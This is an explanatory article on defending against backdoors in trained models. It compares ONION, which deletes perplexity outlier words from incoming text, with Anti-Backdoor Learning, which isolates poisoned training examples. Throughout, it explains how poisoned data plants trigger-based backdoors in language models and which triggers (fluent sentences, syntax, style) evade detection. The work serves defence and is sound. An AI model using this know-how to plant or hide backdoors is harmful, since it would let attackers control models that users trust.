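# ONION and ABL: Defending Against Backdoors by Removing Outlier Words and Isolating Poisoned Training Data

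## What is a backdoor, and where in a model's life can it be stopped?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the output an attacker wants when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose beforehand. This pattern, called the trigger, may be a word, a sentence, a writing style or a patch of pixels. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, the attacker's chosen output is called the target label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the attack for image classifiers in *BadNets*. They were concerned that many users could not afford to train large networks themselves, so they sent the work to a cloud provider or downloaded a finished model, with little means of checking what else it had learned.

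Researchers have since proposed many defences, including two that act at very different stages of a model's life. In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed deleting the words that make each incoming text less fluent, to keep the trigger from reaching the model. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL), Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) proposed a training procedure that identifies suspicious examples by how fast the model learns them, then makes the model forget them. ONION works on text, while the experiments with ABL used images. How the backdoor got into the model determines which defence a user can apply.

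### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers most often create a backdoor through the training data. For example, an attacker might target a model that learns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacker picks some negative reviews, inserts the meaningless word "cf" into each, changes their labels to positive and slips these "poisoned" examples into the dataset. Anyone who then trains a model on that dataset unknowingly plants the backdoor.

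The reason lies in what training does. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's prediction for an example fits the label that came with it. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gives to that label:

loss = −ln *p*

The loss is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 nats when it gives the label a probability of 0.1. A model that has begun to learn the task will give "positive" a low probability for a scathing review, so a scathing review labeled positive produces a high loss. Only the word "cf" in its text supports the label. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to treat "cf" as proof of a positive review, and because the word hardly ever occurs in clean text, this rule doesn't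 make the model's other predictions worse. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) chose rare words for this reason in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, because a common word such as "the" would trigger the backdoor on unrelated texts and reveal the attack.

In one example from Kurita and colleagues, a model gave a sentence calling a film lifeless a 0.10% probability of being positive, and 100% once the sentence contained "cf". They planted that backdoor by tampering with the model's parameters, but poisoned data alone can be as effective. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, on film-review sentences, 10% of which contained a rare-word trigger. The model gave the target label to every test sentence with the trigger. On ordinary sentences it was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 91.1% for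 a model trained on clean data.

Backdoors work the same way in image models. Gu and colleagues took photographs of American traffic signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs, and relabelled those as speed-limit signs. The trained detector read about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. In a companion model, which misread stickered signs at random, they traced the backdoor to three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

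### Measuring an attack

Two figures recur in every experiment. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the exact form, which leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

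ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t* ]

Here *T* adds the trigger to the input *x*, *f* is the trained model, *y* is the correct label and *t* is the target label. An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged clean accuracy. Users usually test a model on ordinary held-out data, which measures only clean accuracy and so doesn't detect the backdoor.

Even after a perfect defence, the ASR would stay above zero, because models without a backdoor also make mistakes and a trigger can itself disturb the text. Cui and colleagues measured ASRs of around 20% on text models trained without any poisoned examples. An ASR of 15% or 20% after a defence may therefore mean that no backdoor is left.

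The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) reached an ASR of about 95% with a rate of 1%, or 100 of their 10,000 film reviews. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, four of six attacks came close to 100% ASR at a rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model, while 100 were too few. The largest models read over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made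 up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Papers do not always calculate the percentage of poisoned examples from the same total. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) reports the percentage of the target class alone, so poisoning 30% of one handwritten digit out of ten means poisoning roughly 3% of the whole dataset.

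Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. In a dirty-label attack, such as the two described above, the attacker changes the label of each poisoned example to the target label, which leaves visible errors. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a dataset of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, each plainly mislabelled.

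A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so that every label stays correct. This makes the model less likely to learn the trigger, because it can learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the bird alone. When Turner and colleagues restricted the ordinary patch attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the images poisoned, only one class passed an ASR of 50%. Successful clean-label attacks have to make the trigger more useful to the model than the picture.

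### The kinds of trigger

Four kinds of trigger recur in work on text. The simplest is a rare word, such as "cf", which papers often list as BadNet after the image attack. A fixed-sentence trigger (InSent or AddSent) is an innocuous remark; Dai and Chen used "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". Both are insertion triggers because they leave the rest of the text unchanged. The other two add no foreign word. A sentence-structure trigger (HiddenKiller or SynBkd) is an unusual grammatical pattern, such as opening a sentence with a subordinate clause. A style trigger (StyleBkd) is the style of the whole text, which may be that of the Bible or of poetry, according to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025). The word, sentence and structure triggers are still standard tests; *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses all three.

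The image triggers vary more in how much of the picture they touch and in whether they look the same each time:

- BadNets is a small patch in the picture, such as a sticker or a checkerboard in one corner.
- Blend is a second image or pattern laid faintly over the first. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) the pattern was a pair of glasses, mixed in so weakly that people hardly noticed it.
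- SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues, is a faint set of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. It is a clean-label attack.
- CL, which some papers call LC, is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues: a small pattern on slightly distorted images that keep their correct labels.
- Dynamic, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, has a different trigger for each image, and the trigger made for one image is meant not to work on another.
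- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, is a slight warping of the whole picture. The warp is fixed, but the pixels that change depend on the image. People who inspected the pictures were fooled by 38.6% of the warped ones and by 8.7% of those with a patch.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on images, classes Dynamic and WaNet as attacks in which the attacker controls the training as well as the data. ABL cannot run if the attacker does the training, so Li and colleagues tested it against Dynamic by using the attack's ready-made trigger generator to produce an ordinary poisoned dataset.

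### Three situations, and where each defence fits

The defender's options depend on how much the attacker controls. Cui and colleagues sort attacks on text models into three situations by what the attacker releases.

In the first, the attacker releases a dataset, and users train their own models on it. The attacker can change the examples and their labels but knows nothing about the model or the training procedure. In the second, the attacker releases a general-purpose pretrained model, which users then fine-tune (train further) on clean data for their own task. The attacker controls the model but does not know the task, and the backdoor often does not survive the fine-tuning. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned one such model on four tasks, its ASR was 73% on film reviews and 80% on hate speech, but 2% on news topics and 1% on spam.

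In the third situation, the attacker releases a model already fine-tuned for a particular task, and the user may use it as released or fine-tune it again. The attacker can have access to everything: the task data, the model and the training. The attack by Kurita and colleagues belongs here because it assumes some knowledge of the task. When Cui and colleagues tested it on a film-review model, its ASR was 100% with the model used as released and 17% after further fine-tuning on a larger set of clean reviews.

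| What the attacker releases | What the attacker controls | ONION on incoming texts | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training examples and their labels | Can act | Can act |
| A pretrained model | The model and its first training, without data from the user's task | Can act | Does not fit |
| A fine-tuned model | At most the task data, the model and all its training | Can act | Does not fit |

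ONION can act in all three because it examines only the input, not the inside of the model. Qi and colleagues designed it to work regardless of who trained the model or on what data. The only earlier text defence they knew of, BKI, searches the training data for suspicious words, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. They also describe a variant of ONION that cleans training texts in advance, which has the same limitation. The main version leaves the backdoor in place and tries to keep it from being activated, so it has to process every input for as long as the model is in use. Whether it succeeds depends on the trigger.

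ABL must be applied during training, while the backdoor forms. Li and colleagues assume a defender who fully controls training but does not know which examples are poisoned, or how many. Only a defender who trains on a released dataset is in that position. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model trains it on clean data, so ABL has no poisoned examples to find. If ABL succeeds, the model has no backdoor, so its inputs don't need to be checked for triggers.

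ABL's forgetting step can also be used on a model that already has a backdoor. Li and colleagues reconstructed likely triggers with another tool, Neural Cleanse, and 500 clean images, then applied the forgetting step to those triggers. On CIFAR-10 this cut the ASR of the BadNets patch from 100% to 0.12%. The procedure doesn't use the other half of ABL, the search for poisoned training examples.

Both defences use measures based on cross-entropy. ONION uses the perplexity computed by an outside language model, GPT-2, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). ABL uses the loss on each training example, computed by the model being trained. ONION flags a word if it makes the text more surprising to GPT-2, whereas ABL flags an example if its loss falls unusually early. The same poisoned review can have a high or low loss, depending on the model that scores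 it. A classifier trained without the trigger might give the false label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats, while one that has learned the trigger might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.105 nats.

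## How does ONION find and remove trigger words?

An insertion trigger such as "cf" has nothing to do with the text around it, so a language model trained on ordinary English gives it a very low probability, and deleting it makes the text easier to predict. ONION looks for such words by deleting each word of an incoming text in turn. It does this before the text reaches the victim model, which is the possibly backdoored model that the user wants to protect.

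### Perplexity

A language model such as GPT-2 works through a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for the whole text. For a text of *n* tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁) )

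where the sum runs over all the tokens. The expression inside the outer brackets is the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The one-letter typing error raised the perplexity more than sevenfold, while reversing the meaning less than doubled it. ONION can therefore find a word that is out of place, but it cannot determine whether the victim model's prediction depends on that word.

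### Scoring and deleting

Qi and colleagues use an unmodified GPT-2 and proceed as follows.

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole text, *p*₀.
2. ONION deletes the first word, and GPT-2 computes the perplexity of what is left, *p*₁. ONION puts the word back, deletes the second word to get *p*₂, and so on to the end of the text.
3. The suspicion score of word *i* is the fall in perplexity that its deletion causes: *fᵢ* = *p*₀ − *pᵢ*.
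4. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold *tₛ*, and the victim model classifies the remaining text.

A large positive score marks an outlier. Most ordinary words score near or below zero, because removing one makes the surrounding text less coherent. ONION scores each word by deleting it from the original text, then removes all the words above the threshold together, without rescoring after each removal.

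Qi and colleagues give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie". The perplexities below are illustrative, with *p*₀ set at 420.

| Deleted word | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 455 | −35 |
| really | 400 | 20 |
| love | 520 | −100 |
| cf | 90 | 330 |
| this | 430 | −10 |
| 3D | 375 | 45 |
| movie | 560 | −140 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION removes only "cf", and the victim model receives "I really love this 3D movie". With a threshold of 0, it also removes "really" and "3D", which leaves "I love this movie". The backdoor stays inactive in both cases, and the extra deletions do no harm in this example.

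Removing normal words is not always harmless. In one real example from Qi and colleagues, "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", ONION removed the trigger "mn", which scored 148.78. In a sentence without a trigger, it removed "screen" from "Arnold's jump from little screen to big" because the word scored 14.68. The phrase "from little to big" is probably easier to predict, but it loses the reference to television.

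A higher threshold would have kept "screen" and still removed "mn", but raising the threshold doesn't work for every pair of words. The word "soccer" scored 86.90 in one clean sentence, while the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a poisoned one, so any threshold low enough to remove "mb" also removes "soccer". Most of the ordinary words that ONION removed were rare. Their average frequency rank in GPT-2's training text was 637,106, compared with 148,340 for the dataset as a whole.

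### What the scoring costs

ONION scores a text of *n* words *n* + 1 times, once in full and once with each word deleted. It can't simply reuse the probabilities from the first scoring, because deleting a word changes the context of every word after it. This also makes the method more informative than a list of improbable words, because the suspicion score includes both the low probability of a trigger such as "cf" and how much harder the trigger makes the next words to predict.

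In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) estimated that one GPT-2 scoring takes about as much computation as one prediction by the BERT classifier they were protecting. The film reviews in their test set averaged 229 words, so ONION would need about 230 scorings for a review that the classifier handles in one pass. Their tweets averaged 17 words and would need about 18 scorings. The scorings are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) list ONION's need for a second large model as a further drawback.

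### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is ONION's only adjustable setting. Qi and colleagues tune it on clean validation data, choosing the lowest value that doesn't hurt the victim model's accuracy. This tuning requires no poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger. A user without clean data can set the threshold to 0, and ONION will then remove every word whose deletion lowers the perplexity. In their tests on short film-review sentences, lowering the threshold clearly reduced the ASR of every attack and hardly changed clean accuracy.

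On longer texts, Yang and colleagues found that deleting more words does not always weaken the attack further. They set the threshold by how many clean texts it spoiled, meaning texts that the classifier got right before the deletions and wrong afterwards. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with a rare-word trigger, a threshold that spoiled about 0.5% of clean texts left 39.6% of poisoned reviews with the attacker's label. At about 1%, the figure fell to 3.5%, but at about 5% it rose to 11.6%. They attribute this rise to a loose threshold also removing the words that express the reviewer's opinion. Without those words, the classifier can label a negative review positive, as the attacker wanted. The same thing happens with offensive language, because swear words are rare and ONION tends to delete them.

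Setting the threshold below 0 makes ONION delete words even when the text becomes slightly less fluent without them. In *TrapVLA* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from written instructions, ONION with a threshold of −5 changed 94.6% of the clean instructions.

Later papers have used both of the original options for setting the threshold. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) sets it to 0 to search unknown datasets, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) calibrates it on clean data when using ONION to detect poisoned texts. Both still use GPT-2 for scoring.

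### Why text length matters

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so one strange word has less influence on it in a long text. A simplified calculation shows how much less. Suppose that each word is one token and that a text of *n* tokens contains one outlier. The other tokens have a perplexity of *b*, and so an average loss of ln *b*. The outlier costs *c* nats more than a typical token, including the damage it does to the prediction of the words after it. The total loss is then *n* ln *b* + *c*, and the average is ln *b* + *c*/*n*. It follows that

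*p*₀ = *b* e^(*c*/*n*)

*pᵢ* = *b*

*fᵢ* = *b* (e^(*c*/*n*) − 1)

An outlier whose loss is 6 nats higher than a typical token's is about 400 times less probable. With a base perplexity of 50, ONION gives it a score of about 41 in a text of 10 tokens, 6.4 in a text of 50 and 1.5 in a text of 200. In a long text of *n* tokens, the score is roughly *bc*/*n*, where *b* is the base perplexity and *c* is the outlier's extra loss in nats, so doubling the length roughly halves the score.

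A threshold of 10 would catch this outlier in the shortest text but miss it in the other two. A threshold of 1 would catch it in all three, but would be far too strict for short texts. In the 10-token text, ONION would delete any word just 0.2 nats harder to predict than a typical one, compared with 4 nats in the 200-token text. Only a threshold of 0 is unaffected by length in this calculation, because the score is positive whenever *c* is positive. But with that threshold, ONION deletes every word that is even slightly harder to predict than the rest.

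The score also depends on how predictable the rest of the text is. If the base perplexity is 200 instead of 50, the same outlier in a 10-token text scores 164 instead of 41. A threshold tuned on edited news articles may therefore be too low for hastily typed messages, where many harmless words would exceed it.

Tuning the threshold separately for each dataset, as Yang and colleagues did, helps when the texts within a dataset are of similar length, but not when a dataset mixes one-line comments and full-page reviews. *Two-in-One* (2023), which tests ONION against an attack on text-generation models, calculates the score from the change in cross-entropy instead of perplexity. This score, *c*/*n* in the notation above, does not depend on the base perplexity but still shrinks as the text gets longer. Multiplying it by *n* would remove that effect too, at least under the simplifying assumptions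 made here.

Another approach is to compute perplexity over short stretches of text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) does this to detect strings of odd characters that make a chatbot ignore its safety training, and finds that windows of 10 tokens work best on average. That filter flags whole prompts rather than deleting words, but the same idea would make a single trigger word easier to detect in a long review, because its effect on perplexity would be averaged over fewer words.

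### Searching over sets of words

ONION judges each word separately, but a trigger may consist of several words that stand out only when they appear together. Qi and colleagues therefore also tried to find the best set of words to delete. Even a 20-word sentence has about a million possible sets, too many to score one by one, so they used two standard search methods.

The first search, particle swarm optimisation, uses 60 candidates, each a version of the text with some words deleted. Each candidate starts with one deletion. In every round it changes at random, with a bias towards the best version it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. The second search, a genetic algorithm, starts from versions with 10% to 30% of their words deleted at random. It then joins the beginning of one good version to the end of another and deletes one more word from the result. Both searches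 try to minimise perplexity, and stop when a round brings no improvement or after 20 rounds.

Qi and colleagues dropped both search methods because they were slower and no better overall. A search run to completion must score at least 1,200 versions of a text, compared with 21 for ONION on a 20-word sentence. The searches also did more damage to clean texts. For BERT models on film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.1 percentage points and the particle swarm by 2.3 to 5.0, while ONION lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. A likely reason is that neither search has a threshold, so both can delete ordinary words as long as the text becomes more predictable.

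The genetic algorithm worked better than ONION against sentence triggers. On a dataset of offensive tweets, it cut the ASR of a sentence trigger from 100% to 16%, whereas ONION cut it only to 59%. However, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 1.3 for ONION. A user who feared sentence triggers and could accept a slower method might reasonably have preferred the genetic algorithm.

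### Cleaning the training data

ONION\*, a variant from an earlier version of the paper by Qi and colleagues, applies the same deletions to the training texts before training begins. If it removes "cf" from the poisoned reviews, the model has no trigger to learn. The reviews keep their false labels, so they still add some errors to the training data.

The scoring then happens only once, and the finished model doesn't need a defense that runs on every input. But it still takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues' film-review training set has about 23,000 reviews averaging 234 words each, which requires about 5.4 million scorings.

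ONION\* worked well against single-word triggers but poorly against trigger sentences. Qi and colleagues compared it with BKI, which discards every training example that contains a suspicious word. On a BERT model with a rare-word backdoor, ONION\* reduced the ASR from 100% to 13%, while BKI reduced it to 79%. With a trigger sentence, ONION\* left the ASR at 97%, while BKI reduced it to 86%. ONION\* usually deletes only some of the words in a trigger sentence, and the model can learn the remaining ones as a trigger. BKI avoids this problem because it removes the whole example.

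The final version, which Qi and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2021, leaves out this variant. It instead compares BKI with the ordinary ONION, which cleans only the texts given to the finished model. In later papers, "ONION" normally means the ordinary method.

### What ONION takes for granted

ONION relies on the trigger being made of separate words. If the trigger is a writing style or a grammatical pattern, deleting any single word will not remove it, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty with such attacks.

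Each trigger word must also be out of place. It need not be rare, since a common word in the wrong position can disturb a sentence too. But an attacker who knows about the defence can choose words that fit the text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* similarly notes that an attacker with full knowledge of a perplexity filter can search for attack strings with low perplexity.

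For ONION to remove a trigger word, deleting that word alone must make the text noticeably more fluent. This fails when the trigger is a natural sentence, such as "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", which Yang and colleagues used. The words fit together, so deleting only "cinema" makes the text less fluent. ONION also gets weaker results when a text contains two rare trigger words. Chen and colleagues explain this in the same way, but a simpler explanation is that ONION has to catch both words, because the one it misses may be enough to activate the backdoor. The calculation above does not support Chen and colleagues' explanation for two unrelated words. In a 10-token text with a base perplexity of 50 and two outliers of 6 nats each, deleting one lowers the perplexity from 166 to 97, a larger fall than with a single outlier.

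Finally, ONION needs a scoring language model that suits the text, or ordinary words will look like outliers. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaces GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on source code, and *Two-in-One* uses a German GPT-2 for German text. The scoring model must also be free of tampering. An attacker who had trained it to assign "cf" a high probability could give the trigger a suspicion score near zero, and ONION would leave it in the text. A user who has downloaded the victim model from an unknown source should therefore get the scoring model from a different source.

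## How much protection does ONION give, and which triggers does it miss?

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), tweets labelled offensive or harmless (OffensEval) and news texts on four topics (AG News). They attacked BERT and an older kind of text classifier, the BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. They tested some of the BERT models straight after the attack and others after further fine-tuning on clean data.

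Three of the five attacks inserted individual words, which were rare ("cf") in one attack, moderately common ("stop") in another and very common ("with") in the third. RIPPLES, the attack by Kurita and colleagues, also uses rare words but is built to survive fine-tuning. The last attack, InSent, inserted a whole sentence. The word attacks put one trigger word into each film-review sentence, three into each tweet and five into each news text.

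Across all 39 combinations of dataset, model and attack, ONION lowered the ASR by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. The results varied widely by trigger. The table shows the ASR on BERT with ONION. Without a defence, it was between 93% and 100%. The RIPPLES row is for fine-tuned models, and the other rows are for models tested straight after the attack.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
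|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 38% | 53% | 52% |
| Moderately common words | 33% | 23% | 13% |
| Very common words | 39% | 23% | 13% |
| Rare words (RIPPLES) | 62% | 50% | 64% |
| Sentence | 76% | 59% | 37% |

ONION did worse against rare words than against common ones. The gap was small on film reviews, where each text contained only one trigger word, and widest on news, where each contained five. This is probably because a single leftover "cf" is enough to activate the backdoor, whereas a leftover "with" is weaker evidence, since the model also saw that word in many clean training texts with other labels.

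### What happened to individual texts

Qi and colleagues looked more closely at 912 film-review sentences, each with one rare trigger word. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of them, a recall of 76%. It also removed many ordinary words, so only 56% of the words it deleted were triggers (its precision). In the 222 sentences that kept the trigger, the attack always succeeded. In the other 690 it succeeded 18% of the time, which gives the overall figure:

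(222 × 100% + 690 × 18.1%) / 912 ≈ 38%

Missed triggers therefore account for about two-thirds of the successful attacks. Much of the remaining third probably has nothing to do with the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of data with no poisoned examples, it still gave the target label to 12% of the triggered sentences. ONION could improve a lot by finding more triggers, but has little to gain on sentences where it already finds them.

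Deleting ordinary words may do some harm, although Qi and colleagues concluded that it does almost none. In their results, among sentences that lost their trigger, the ASR was 15% when ONION deleted nothing else and 33% when it also deleted four or more ordinary words, although the latter group had only 42 sentences. The model classified 90% of clean sentences correctly when ONION deleted nothing and about 82% when it deleted something. The deletions may not explain the whole gap, because unusual sentences may be harder to classify anyway.

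However, the groups in that breakdown average 87.8%, while the paper reports 89.95% for the same test set. If the breakdown is correct, ONION lowered clean accuracy by about three points rather than the reported 0.9. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, reran ONION on this dataset with the same trigger words and measured a loss of 2.8 points.

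### An independent benchmark

Cui and colleagues built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that runs twelve attacks and five defences through a single pipeline, with the same data and victim model for every defence. The defences are ONION, BKI, their own method CUBE, and two that perturb the input, STRIP and RAP. The toolkit measures ASR, clean accuracy, and how much a trigger changes a text's perplexity, grammar and meaning.

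For the training-time tests, they poisoned 10% of the training examples, chosen regardless of label. The table gives the ASR for a BERT model on film-review sentences. In the last column, they removed exactly the poisoned examples before training, so it shows roughly the best result any filter could achieve.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION on test texts | ONION on training texts | BKI | CUBE | Perfect filter |
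|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 20.5% | 29.9% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Sentence | 100% | 95.5% | 49.8% | 33.6% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Syntax | 86.1% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Style | 77.3% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

In its normal role of cleaning test texts, ONION almost neutralised the rare-word trigger but hardly affected the sentence trigger. With the syntax and style triggers, the attack success rate rose by five to seven points, probably because ONION deleted words that supported the correct label while leaving the sentence structure or style intact. ONION also lowered clean accuracy by four to seven points, far more than Qi and colleagues reported.

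The benchmark's results for cleaning training texts also differ from the original ones. Qi and colleagues found that their variant, ONION\*, beat BKI on every single-word attack. With very common trigger words on BERT, ONION\* lowered the ASR by 77 points, compared with 26 for BKI. With rare trigger words on a BiLSTM, the reductions were 67 and 19 points. In the benchmark, BKI did better against both the rare-word and sentence triggers. ONION's ASR on the sentence trigger was 49.8% in the benchmark, much lower than the 97% that Qi and colleagues measured. Some of the benchmark's poisoned examples already belonged to the target class, which makes the trigger less useful to the model and may explain part of the difference. Neither comparison is enough to rank the two methods.

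Missed triggers do more harm in training data than in test texts, because they can still plant the backdoor. On AG News, ONION cut the rare-word ASR to 10% when it cleaned the test texts but left it at 99% when it cleaned the training texts. If ONION had missed only one in ten of the roughly 10,800 poisoned training texts, the model would still have trained on more than 1,000 texts with intact triggers, about 1% of the dataset.

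### How CUBE handles syntax and style

CUBE does not look for suspicious words. Cui and colleagues had noticed that a model trained on poisoned data represents triggered texts differently from clean ones. When they plotted the model's last hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes for each text just before classifying it, the poisoned texts formed a cluster of their own. CUBE uses this pattern to filter the dataset:

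1. It trains a model on the whole dataset, poisoned examples included, and records the hidden state of every training text.
2. It compresses each hidden state to ten numbers with a standard technique called UMAP, then groups nearby texts into clusters with an algorithm called HDBSCAN.
3. For each label, it keeps only the largest cluster and discards all the other texts. The user then trains a new model on what is left.

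This works for any trigger that the model represents distinctly, whether or not the trigger contains an odd word. CUBE cut the syntax ASR from 86.1% to 45.6% and the style ASR from 77.3% to 22.4%, while clean accuracy stayed above 90%. The style ASR is lower than the perfect filter's, which can only be due to chance differences between training runs or the loss of some clean examples.

CUBE relies on the clean texts forming the largest cluster for each label. It can also fail on an easy trigger, and on a hate-speech dataset the rare-word attack still succeeded 100% of the time against it. Like BKI, it needs access to the training data.

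### Why fluent triggers leave no outlier

Cui and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the average GPT-2 perplexity of the film-review sentences. Rare words raised it by 413, which makes them easy for ONION to detect. Inserted sentences lowered it by 142 and the syntax trigger by 167. The inserted sentence, a plain remark about watching a film, is easier to predict than the clipped review text around it. The most surprising words are therefore often the reviewer's own, and ONION deletes those and leaves the trigger.

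The style trigger raised perplexity by 228 and still got past ONION, because biblical wording makes the whole text unusual. Deleting one archaic word leaves all the others, so no single deletion lowers the perplexity very much. High perplexity therefore helps ONION only if one or a few words cause most of it.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) similarly concludes that perplexity filtering works against word triggers but is insufficient against sentence and syntax triggers. Recent attacks still exploit this weakness. In *TrapVLA*, whose triggers are fluent phrases in instructions to robots, ONION with a threshold of 0 removed at least one trigger word from only 2.7% of the triggered instructions. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the ASR of Paraesthesia, an attack that uses an emotional style as its trigger, stayed between 98% and 100% on news texts after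 ONION.

With style triggers, the backdoor may contribute little even to a very high ASR. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave triggered texts to models trained only on clean data. On film-review sentences rewritten in the style of poetry, song lyrics, Shakespeare or the Bible, a clean BERT model chose the target label 79% to 85% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for a backdoored one. The rewriting had made some texts very unlike the training data, and had changed the meaning of others so much that the target label was correct.

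The same test gave clean-model ASRs of 25% for the syntax trigger on film reviews and only 4% to 6% on tweets and news, so most of the syntax attack's success does come from the backdoor. The benchmark suggests the same for the style trigger, contrary to Shen and colleagues' result. Cui and colleagues measured an ASR of 29% after removing all the poisoned examples, so the backdoor would account for most of the 82.6% that remains after ONION. It is unclear which style baseline is typical.

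Shen and colleagues proposed subtracting the clean model's ASR from the backdoored model's, and also used this difference to evaluate ONION. For the syntax trigger on BERT, the difference was 72.72 points on film reviews and 95.43 on tweets, exactly the same with ONION as without any defence. This match is suspicious because ONION normally changes at least a few predictions, as it did in the benchmark, so these results add little to the evidence against ONION.

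### Several triggers in one text

ONION is less likely to catch every trigger word when a text contains several. If it caught each one independently with a probability of 76%, its recall on film-review sentences, it would catch every trigger in 44% of texts with three (0.76³) and 25% of texts with five (0.76⁵). These are rough estimates, because real triggers are not independent, and tweets and news differ from film reviews.

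Li, Wu and colleagues tested ONION on offensive tweets and found that the attack success rate was still 37% with three rare words in each tweet, compared with 13% with one. They also ran the sentence attack twice, inserting a single sentence each time, and ONION reduced the success rate by 45 points in one run and 37 in the other. Differences of less than about eight points between such experiments may therefore be noise, but the gap between three rare words and one is 24 points.

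Extra triggers also make ordinary words look suspicious. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "a solid examination of the bb male midlife mn crisis mb". ONION reduced it to "a solid examination of the bb midlife", removing two triggers and two ordinary words but leaving the trigger "bb". In a shorter sentence with five triggers, it deleted "routine", "harmless", "diversion", "little" and "else" and kept four of the triggers. When much of the preceding text is nonsense, an ordinary word can be as hard to predict as a trigger. Deleting one trigger still leaves an odd text, and the next most suspicious word may well be an ordinary one.

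### Why the first results on sentences looked better

On film-review sentences, Qi and colleagues found that ONION cut the ASR of a sentence trigger on BERT from 100% to 76%. Three later studies found much less protection, with ASRs of 95.5% in the benchmark, 96.2% for Li, Wu and colleagues and 99.8% for He and colleagues.

The wording of the trigger does not explain this, at least for Li, Wu and colleagues, who used the same sentence as Qi and colleagues, "I watched this 3D movie". A more cautious threshold probably does not explain it either. ONION lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points in their experiment and 3.9 in the benchmark, compared with 1.9 in the original, so it was probably deleting at least as many words.

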